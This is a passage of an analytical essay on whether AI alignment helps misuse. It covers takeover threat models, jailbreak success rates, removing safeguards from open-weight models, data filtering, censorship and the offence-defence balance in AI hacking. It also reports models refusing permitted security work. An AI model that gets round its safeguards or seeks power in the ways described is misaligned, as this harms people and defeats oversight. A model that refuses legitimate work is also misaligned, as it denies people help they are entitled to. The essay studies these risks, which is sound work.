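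Campolo would go further and build AI that thinks independently, forming its own values by learning and reflecting, as people do, instead of taking orders. Bad actors could look for one that happened to share their aims, but Campolo thinks they would choose an obedient AI instead, because nearly all research goes into building obedient AI. This is probably right, but it also means that adversaries would still have obedient AI even if independent thinkers were built. Campolo also admits that nobody yet knows how to build AI that thinks critically about its goals.

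Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", but think that some influential techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. They also propose a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over the AI.

Their conclusion rests on the claim that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, without any alignment. This is more convincing for misuse that involves delegating work to an AI than for misuse that involves asking it for advice. An adversary who wants to hand over a year-long project needs an AI that stays on the task, since nobody will check every step. But someone who wants advice and can recognise a good answer can keep asking an unreliable model until it gives one. Better alignment would save this person some time, but it would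 help the adversary who wants to delegate much more.

The trials with biology novices do not test the claim either, because the models had already been through alignment training. To measure what alignment itself adds, researchers would have to give one group a model before that training and another group the same model after it, with misuse safeguards switched off for both.

### How dangerous is the alternative?

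Even if alignment helps adversaries, unaligned AI may be worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma between a *takeover catastrophe*, in which a misaligned AGI disempowers humanity, and a *misuse catastrophe*, in which people use an aligned AGI to do something similar. They think the tradeoff might also exist for current AI, but with less severe risks on both sides.

The case for expecting a takeover relies on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AGI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to count grains of sand would both benefit from more computers, more money and nobody being able to switch them off. If an AGI could easily disempower humanity, it might therefore do so to pursue a goal that has nothing to do with us.

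The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that more power keeps helping if the goal is open-ended, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight", and that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI.

The other objection they consider is that an AGI may not pursue any single goal consistently, and might instead have many competing habits, each triggered by a particular situation. They reply that training selects for useful habits, so some of them could well involve seeking power, and that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan. They consider the takeover argument credible but not established, and concede that an AGI with limited goals, or with habits instead of plans, might be misaligned without being so dangerous.

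Yum is more pessimistic about alignment. He considers *language agents*, AI systems that store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences in text files and use a language model for most of their reasoning. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this design makes alignment easier, because people can state a goal in plain words and read the system's reasons. Yum replies that making it easier to give AI goals also makes it easier to give it harmful ones. He concludes that more systems with harmful goals will probably appear, and that using language agents to make alignment easier will probably do more harm than good.

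Reading an AI's plans might even reassure an adversary. Yum imagines an organisation that wants a biological weapon but fears that its AI will make a dangerous mistake. If the organisation can check the AI's reasoning, it may decide to go ahead. Believing that alignment has become easy could have the same effect, even if the belief is false.

Yum gives three reasons to expect the harm to outweigh the benefits. Some harms, such as extinction, are permanent, while none of the benefits are. Legitimate projects such as cancer diagnosis must pass tests and win approval, but criminals can start at once. Causing damage is also generally easier than keeping something beneficial working. He calls these reasons speculative, and thinks it would be too rash to give up language agents altogether.

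The best reply to Yum comes from Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers he criticises. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that there may be difficult tradeoffs between misalignment and misuse, but finds two mistakes in how Yum weighs the good things aligned AI might do against the bad. First, many of them, including better surveillance and better cancer detection, would probably happen whether or not anyone solved alignment. Kirk-Giannini says we should count only the difference that alignment makes. Second, Yum's list of harms leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main thing that alignment is supposed to prevent.

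On this account, alignment makes the world safer if

f × T > g × M

where f is the amount by which alignment lowers the chance of a takeover catastrophe, T is the harm such a catastrophe would do, g is the amount by which alignment raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe, and M is the harm that one would do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment lowers the chance of a takeover from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 7%. If each catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, alignment prevents 0.06 × 100 = 6 units of expected harm and adds 0.04 × 100 = 4, so it is worth having. Someone who counted all the misuse, including the 3% that would have happened anyway, would compare 6 with 7 and wrongly conclude that alignment does more harm than good. This is the same mistake as blaming the safe-opening device for everything the gang steals, including what it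 would have stolen without the device.

The answer also depends on how bad each harm would be. If a permanent dictatorship would be twice as bad as an AI takeover, the right side becomes 8 and alignment makes things worse. Nobody has good estimates of f or g, and people disagree about T and M for moral as well as factual reasons.

Elsewhere in his paper, Yum argues that the results of misaligned AI are often fairly harmless, and mentions a virtual assistant that gave an unhelpful reply about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a takeover are thinking of advanced systems that pursue the wrong goal competently. A weak system's mistakes are poor evidence about such systems. Kirk-Giannini's reply is a strong objection to Yum's claim that alignment is harmful on balance, but it does not address the claim that alignment would enable more harmful systems.

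Some measures can lower one risk without raising the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that slowing the race between companies or states would reduce both, since competitors in a hurry take less care. They expect independent risk assessments and clearer liability for harm to reduce both as well. They also think that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Governments can affect the motives, resources and supervision of people who might misuse AI. By assumption, governments could not influence a sufficiently powerful AI that had already decided to seize control.

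### What happens when many people have one?

The dilemma so far involves a single AGI. In an August 2024 forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers what happens when obedient AGI spreads. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because he thinks making AI follow instructions is easier than giving it good values.

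The first holders could try to stop anyone else from building an AGI, which people in this debate call a *pivotal act*. Herd originally thought they probably wouldn't. If AI improves fairly slowly, they would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch the whole world for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. AGI would then spread, and each copy could make itself more intelligent. Eventually somebody would order one to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks that whoever does this first probably wins, which gives the most vicious holder an advantage over more decent people who are still hoping for peace.

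He compares this to a *Prisoner's Dilemma* played only once. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. Whether the comparison fits depends on what the holders want. Suppose there are two holders, and peace is worth 3 to each, a war in which both attack is worth 1, and being attacked while waiting is worth 0. It is a true Prisoner's Dilemma if ruling the world after a successful surprise attack is worth 4, because each holder should then attack even if the other is certain to stay peaceful. But if ruling the world is worth only 2, a holder should attack only if it fears that the other will. Inspections and reassurance could then keep the peace, which makes Herd's scenario much easier to escape than in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

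With enough holders, somebody will probably put a high value on ruling the world. If there are n holders and each has the same independent chance q of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one attacks within t years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

Suppose q, the chance that a given holder attacks in a given year, is one in a thousand. With five holders, the chance of an attack within 50 years is about 22%, and with 100 holders it is over 99%. These figures assume that q stays the same, although a treaty could lower it and a crisis could raise it. The danger from misuse recurs every year that somebody has the means, whereas the danger from misalignment may largely pass once people know how to prevent it.

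Discussion with readers changed Herd's mind about the middle of the story. Two days after posting, he wrote that the danger of letting AGI spread now seemed so obvious that the first holders would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even a risky one. He also thought humanity could survive with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped those governments would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other countries, and use their AGI to work out how to build one with good values. In a later comment on US policy in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he reasons that governments will recognise AGI's importance for national security, and that the United States might then work with China to slow its spread.

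Commenters on the post raised several objections. One saw a contradiction, because if the first attack wins, a pivotal act can't be so difficult. The reply was that an act can succeed and still be extremely bloody, and that the worst of the holders may be the one who attempts it. Another doubted that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, and thought biotechnology was the most likely exception. A third pointed out that every holder would have a superhuman adviser, so even an AI that only follows orders should warn its user before starting a war that would clearly be disastrous for everyone.

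That last objection is a reason to worry less about holders who would attack by mistake or out of panic, but not about a holder who has heard the warning and still wants to attack. The scenario also requires that AGI follow orders, spread widely and give an advantage to whoever attacks first, and none of these conditions follows from the meaning of alignment.

### Power or control?

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen raises a similar worry about alignment with a different argument. Nielsen thinks the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes from the power it would provide, whether people or machines use it. ASI here means AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Most of the debate is about whether such a system would escape human control, which Nielsen thinks is the wrong focus.

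The underlying fear is of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but if one exists, ASI might find it centuries before people would have, and after that it makes little difference whether the ASI was obedient. Nielsen thinks alignment work reduces some risks but also makes ASI far easier to develop commercially, which brings dangerous capabilities closer. He calls this work a form of "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it to satisfy customers who want AI that does as they ask, while nobody has the same incentive to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

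This argument rests on the empirical claim that alignment research speeds up AI as a whole, and does not require the adversary to have an aligned AI. Nielsen gives no estimate of the effect. Some effect is plausible, since an AI that nobody can direct is hard to sell. A large effect would also complicate Kirk-Giannini's comparison, whose baseline is a world where AI research continues at its normal rate without any alignment strategy. Without alignment, companies might build powerful AI more slowly, and f would then be smaller than it looks.

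Guest and colleagues share part of this concern but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They want progress on safeguards to be fast relative to progress on capabilities, and accept that some alignment work could have the opposite effect. They advise governments and charities to fund the work that reduces risk most for each increase in usefulness, since companies will pay for usefulness themselves. They also suggest sharing some findings only with groups that are trying to reduce the risks.

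One of Nielsen's readers proposed solving the problem he describes by aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader thought this was feasible because people have often foreseen the dangers of a technology early, as they did with the nuclear chain reaction, and an ASI should be able to do the same. Another reader argued that other defences only buy time, while a truly aligned ASI could provide a lasting solution.

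Nielsen's essay partly answers this. He thinks armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge, and that an AI that seeks the truth without restriction is easier to build than one that respects limits people can't agree on. An ASI with the reader's principle would therefore protect us only if every other ASI had it too, or if it could stop the ones that didn't. Stopping them would be a pivotal act, with all the risks Herd describes.

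## Can a technology be built so that it does not serve whoever holds it?

An AI that withholds dangerous knowledge would be one example of a technology that does not serve everyone who holds it. An older example is the coded lock on an American nuclear weapon. A soldier, ally or thief who has the weapon cannot set it off without the code. The lock lowers u, the chance that an adversary who has the weapon can use it, but does not change r, the chance that the weapon reaches an adversary.

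### Locks on nuclear weapons

The official name for these locks is *permissive action links*, or PALs. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes them as "coded switches" that supplement the rules on who may use a weapon.

They date from a time when the United States was stationing nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for allied forces to use. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President John F. Kennedy's decision to fit locks to all of them, along with advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

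1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would give "probably decisive protection against individual psychotics" and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not guarantee that a seized weapon would stay useless. To guarantee that, engineers would have to develop weapons that destroyed themselves if somebody tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy still chose the most extensive of five options, at a cost of about $23 million.

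A lock separates possession from use only while someone other than the holder has the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders at any level could hold the code, and that giving it to the American officer who guarded the weapon would restore the old levels of readiness and control. That option mattered to the armed forces, who feared being unable to fire in time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

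Locks might also encourage governments to deploy or share more weapons. Kennedy had earlier halted the spread of nuclear weapons among NATO allies because of doubts about their security, and his 1962 order covered weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed". The locks removed one objection to sharing, but the alliance had other reasons to share, so this doesn't show that the locks caused any sharing.

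Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 weapons abroad, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of unauthorised use. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. A lock that cuts the risk from each weapon to a fifth lowers the total to about 1 in 5,000. If the government then feels safe enough to station 3,000 weapons abroad, the total rises to about 1 in 1,700, which is still lower than it was without the lock. The risk of unauthorised use ends up higher than it was originally only if the number of weapons grows more than fivefold. But extra weapons also bring dangers that no lock affects, such as a government that has the code and decides to use them.

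### Refusals and monitoring

AI developers have three main safeguards that resemble a lock in some way:

| Safeguard | Whom it stops best | Whom it does not stop | What happens if the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | People who ask openly and give up | People who persist or hide their purpose | Users can weaken it |
| Monitoring by the company that hosts the model | Customers who persist | The company itself, and anyone with a copy | Users can leave it out |
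| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Anyone who lacks the missing knowledge | People who can supply that knowledge | Much of the protection remains |

In *refusal training*, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests. They also invent ways of tricking the model and then train it to resist them. Persistent attackers still often succeed. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks from the public. Developers' own figures showed that attackers given ten tries got past a model's defences about half the time.

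If each try is independent, a 50% success rate over ten tries means a success rate of only about 7% per try, because 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. At that rate, the model would stop most people who try only a few times, but nearly everyone who makes 50 attempts would succeed at least once.

Refusals also depend on whether a request looks malicious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, 30 hacking requests that stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get round refusals. It refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI set without an openly malicious purpose, so an attacker could try leaving the purpose out.

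Refusing all such tasks would stop more attackers, but it would also turn away people who test software for a living. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the safety organisation SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, while under attack, turned to the Chinese model GLM 5.2 after a commercial model refused to help.

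A company that runs a model on its own computers can do more to stop persistent users. It can use separate programs called *classifiers* to check requests and answers, and it can close the account of someone who has reworded the same dangerous question fifty times. It can also fix weaknesses that people report, and there are many. According to The Next Web, the research group Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two hosted models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

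Companies usually combine several safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. If a model wrongly answers 10% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 10% of those answers, only 1% of the requests succeed. But that figure holds only if the two fail independently. If the same disguise gets past both, the figure could be close to 10%.

Monitoring is weaker than a PAL in one respect. It protects a model only while the model stays on the company's computers, whereas a PAL is part of the weapon and moves with it.

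### When anyone can download the weights

A model's built-in refusals travel with it because they are part of its weights. Refusal training adjusts some of those weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that this takes very little money and effort. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while training it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often don't detect the change.

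Legal conditions are a weak substitute for built-in limits. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Someone who downloads a model can make unlimited copies, work in private and start again after every failure, whereas a thief with a locked bomb has only one bomb, which many people are looking for. Only one person has to succeed in disabling the model's safeguards, because that person can then publish the altered version. Bengio and colleagues report that many open-weight models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

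Outside evaluations of GLM-5.2 suggest that some users would not need to alter it. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in hacking or dual-use biology. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested only what people could get by asking, so it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily they could misuse the model.

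Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the next model, GLM-5.3, to strengthen its safeguards, but they still seem weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple methods to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The comparison also favours hosted models, since a company can put classifiers around them, but an attacker faces the same difference in practice.

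Researchers have tried to make open-weight models *tamper-resistant*, so that their safeguards survive further training. One approach, *unlearning*, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Unlearning had probably hidden most of the knowledge rather than erased it, if so few examples can restore it.

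### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. A model that has only been trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge and could reveal it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly than changes made after training. Filtering also seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This is plausible because developing a weapon requires many pieces of specialised knowledge, whereas a model can put together an insult from ordinary words.

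However, the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure filtering catches all the dangerous material, and removing that material can also remove useful abilities.

The Chinese company Moonshot found both benefits and limits in filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in later training. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

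Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The test asked each to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts per task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, together with Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
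| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Without them, it would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, so they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. But they also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If each exploit succeeded or failed independently, an attack that needed five such exploits would succeed about 35% of the time instead of 61%.

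According to Maier, Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that the released model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot's figures place the released model 4.7 points below DeepSeek's, while the unfiltered version would have been 4.8 points above it. The 9.5-point gap between the two versions may therefore understate how much the removals reduced uplift, because an attacker who already has DeepSeek's model gains little from a slightly worse one. This reasoning has the same weakness as any comparison with the previous release, which is that small increases add up over successive releases.

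The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model independently on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new networks, which no open-weight model had done before, and reported no refusals. The results show that the model was still a very capable hacking tool after the removals, but AISI did not test the unfiltered version, so they don't show how much the removals achieved.

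Hacking is probably a hard case for filtering, because finding a flaw in order to repair it takes most of the knowledge an attacker needs. No developer can remove that knowledge and still sell a good programming assistant. Biology may be easier, since most users of a general assistant would never notice that it knew little about dangerous viruses.

### Is a well-aligned model easier to corrupt?

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier it may be for someone else to reverse those values. To behave well, a model needs a clear internal distinction between good and bad behaviour, and an adversary may be able to flip that distinction while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

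West and Aydin sketch three ways this might happen. An adversary could alter the model's internal activity, manipulate its input, or use a second model to rewrite its output. Their main example is political slant, such as turning a neutral answer about the war in Ukraine into a pro-Russian one.

West and Aydin's article is an opinion column and includes no experiments. It cites earlier research showing that a long enough prompt can amplify any tendency to misbehave that remains in a model, however small. This research is a good reason to doubt that imperfect alignment is secure. West and Aydin say it also supports the stronger claim that more alignment makes things worse, but it doesn't show that.

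The available figures suggest that the paradox does not have a large effect on ordinary users' attempts to trick models. If it did, newer and better-aligned models should be easier to trick, but Bengio and colleagues show a slight fall in the success rate of attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds of automated attacks than the closed American models, which had more extensive safeguards.

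Neither comparison is a clean test, because the models differed in many other ways and developers specifically train them to resist known tricks. A better experiment would give several copies of one model different amounts of alignment training and measure how much effort it takes to reverse each copy's values. The paradox could still hold for adversaries who can alter a model's internal activity, because a clearer distinction between good and bad is plausibly easier to find there.

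The best reply to the paradox is that reversing a well-aligned model helps an adversary only if the result is more harmful than a model that never had much alignment training. Someone who has the aligned model's weights could use such a model instead. The paradox also does not apply to data filtering, because reversing a model's values does not teach it virology it never learned.

Rewriting a model's answers is a more serious possibility, because it doesn't require access to the model's weights. West and Aydin imagine an autocratic state that cannot train its own chatbot, so it secretly forwards its citizens' questions to a foreign one and edits the replies. This would help a propagandist, but an editor can only change the slant of an answer and cannot extract instructions that the model declined to give.

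### Do safeguards equip censors?

The other objection has more evidence. Ball and Hackemann argue that censors can use every stage of alignment, just as safety teams can. A developer can filter information about a massacre out of the training data as easily as information about a pathogen, train a model to refuse questions about a president, or use a classifier to delete criticism before anyone reads it.

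They document cases at each stage. Chinese companies reportedly filter politically sensitive keywords out of their training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then immediately replace it with a refusal.

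Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk said publicly that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and the hidden instructions that guide it apparently changed soon afterwards. Some of the changes led it to praise Hitler, which suggests that this form of control is easy but imprecise.

CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. But the difference may not come from deliberate alignment. Ball and Hackemann note that even Western models avoid some topics in simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training.

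The cases show that censors use these methods, but not how much the methods harm citizens. Without them, a government could still ban foreign models, as China already does, or block websites, as censors did long before chatbots. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge this objection. But a ban is obvious and deprives the country of a useful tool. Alignment methods let a government keep the tool and leave out the criticism, and many users may never notice, so the methods probably give censors more than trivial help.

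Ball and Hackemann also give the best argument against abandoning alignment research for this reason. Without it, models would help criminals more and do more harm to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. They propose outside audits and standard tests that could reveal suppressed information without the developer's cooperation. Publishing better tests would probably help users more than censors. Censors could use them to look for gaps in their censorship, but China's regulator already has tests of its own.

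Tamper-resistant models could also make censorship harder to undo. Users can retrain an open-weight model to discuss forbidden politics for the same reason they can retrain it to discuss forbidden weapons. Some people see jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, much like software that gets around national internet filters. A method that made refusals permanent would remove that safeguard. Data filtering comes closest, because a model cannot describe an event missing from its training data unless somebody tells it about the event.

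Ball and Hackemann therefore want many competing models, so that people can ask another model when one leaves something out. This is a sensible defence against censors, but it also lets an adversary choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

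## When a powerful capability spreads, do attackers or defenders gain more?

An adversary may be able to pick the AI model with the weakest safeguards, but defenders can use the same model. The fifth assumption is that the added harm outweighs the help to defenders and the solution's other benefits. As a capability spreads, r rises, and the verdict depends largely on whether d, the harm prevented, also rises.

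### What decides who gains

Shevlane and Dafoe study what happens when researchers publish knowledge that other people could misuse. They compare fields by asking, in effect, five questions:

- Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Can attackers and defenders understand it and put it to use?
- How many more people will look for a fix once they know about the problem?
- Does an effective fix exist?
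- How long does it take, and what does it cost, to get the fix to everyone who needs it?

For a flaw in a widely used program, most factors favour defenders. Attackers can search the program themselves, so they may find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. The supplier has people who understand the code and can often write a patch within days. Sending the patch to another million computers costs almost nothing.

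The answers are different if a researcher publishes a way to make a virus spread more easily. Few groups that want to cause an epidemic can do original research, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest, so the paper may give them something they would never have found. Health authorities can read it too, but there may be no treatment, and developing one takes much longer than writing a patch. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people one at a time.

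Publication in biology doesn't always favour attackers. Vaccine developers needed the published genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus, while an attacker had little use for it because the virus was already spreading around the world. Publishing a software flaw doesn't always favour defenders either, because some medical devices and other equipment may never get the patch.

### When both sides invest more

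The balance can also shift as a capability improves. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, growing investment by attackers and defenders helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified version of the cyberattack model shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with chance s, independently of each other. Defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can therefore use a flaw only if they have found it and defenders have not, which has a chance of s × (1 − s). The chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is

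1 − (1 − s(1 − s))ⁿ

If both sides search very little, attackers usually find nothing. If both search fairly hard, they find different flaws, and attackers need only one that the defenders missed. If both search almost exhaustively, attackers find nearly everything, but the defenders have already fixed it. The middle column of the table gives the results for a program with ten flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers can break in, if every fix is installed | Attackers can break in, if only 70% of fixes are installed |
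|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 95% | 39% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 97% |

An AI that lets everyone find flaws cheaply raises s for both attackers and defenders. In this model, a bad period may come before a good one, so a rise in attacks soon after the capability spreads would not show that defenders lose in the end.

But the good period may not arrive. In the right-hand column, the computer's owner has only a 70% chance of installing each fix. Searching harder then hardly helps, because attackers can use the flaws that defenders found and the owner didn't patch. The number of flaws in the model is also fixed, whereas programmers keep writing code with new flaws.

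### How quickly hacking ability spreads

Hacking ability in 2026 is a good test of these ideas because several groups have measured how long this ability takes to spread from closed models, whose weights only the developer has, to open-weight ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

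The first part used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking ciphers. AISI graded them by the experience a person would typically need:

- 18 required a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 required about one to three years in the field.
- 19 required three to ten years.
- 8 required more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches were the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

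The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack on its own. AISI's experts built simulated networks in which each step of the attack depends on earlier ones. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

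Using both parts together, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one attempt at such a task with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4-Pro, which matters if they can fail unnoticed and try again.

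AISI cautions that its simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. It had fewer networks than tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, since it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. The results apply only to hacking, not to biology or anything else.

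Three months later, Epoch AI published a figure at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The two groups tested different skills. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen existing benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. AISI's short tasks covered a broader range of skills, and its simulated networks also tested how well models handle long plans.

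In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI warned in July that its own figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

A jump like this makes any lag measured in months imprecise. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and a new one scores 80 in April. Two open-weight models come out in August, one scoring 55 and the other 79. Both beat the February model but not the April one, so both count as six months behind, although the second is only one point below the April model.

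The measured lag also depends on the starting date. AISI counted from the release of one model to the release of another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as a comparison with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which seems to count back from October. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and counting back from then would make the lag roughly four to five and a half months, well within AISI's range.

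Other estimates are broadly similar:

| Source | Open-weight model | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Several | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Study in *Import AI* | GLM-5 | Hacking tasks, by the time they take experts | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
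| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The 5.7-month figure comes from a study that Jack Clark summarised in his newsletter *Import AI*, which 4o4-ai reposted. The last row, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), suggests that open-weight models may be closer to the leaders overall than in hacking. On the same date, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AISI has since found that the gap in hacking ability "has broadly held", although open-weight models can now do considerably more than they could in July.

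Defenders with the best closed models can use these lags to prepare. But the figures only show when attackers could obtain a capability, not when they will use it well.

### The release of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The following week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

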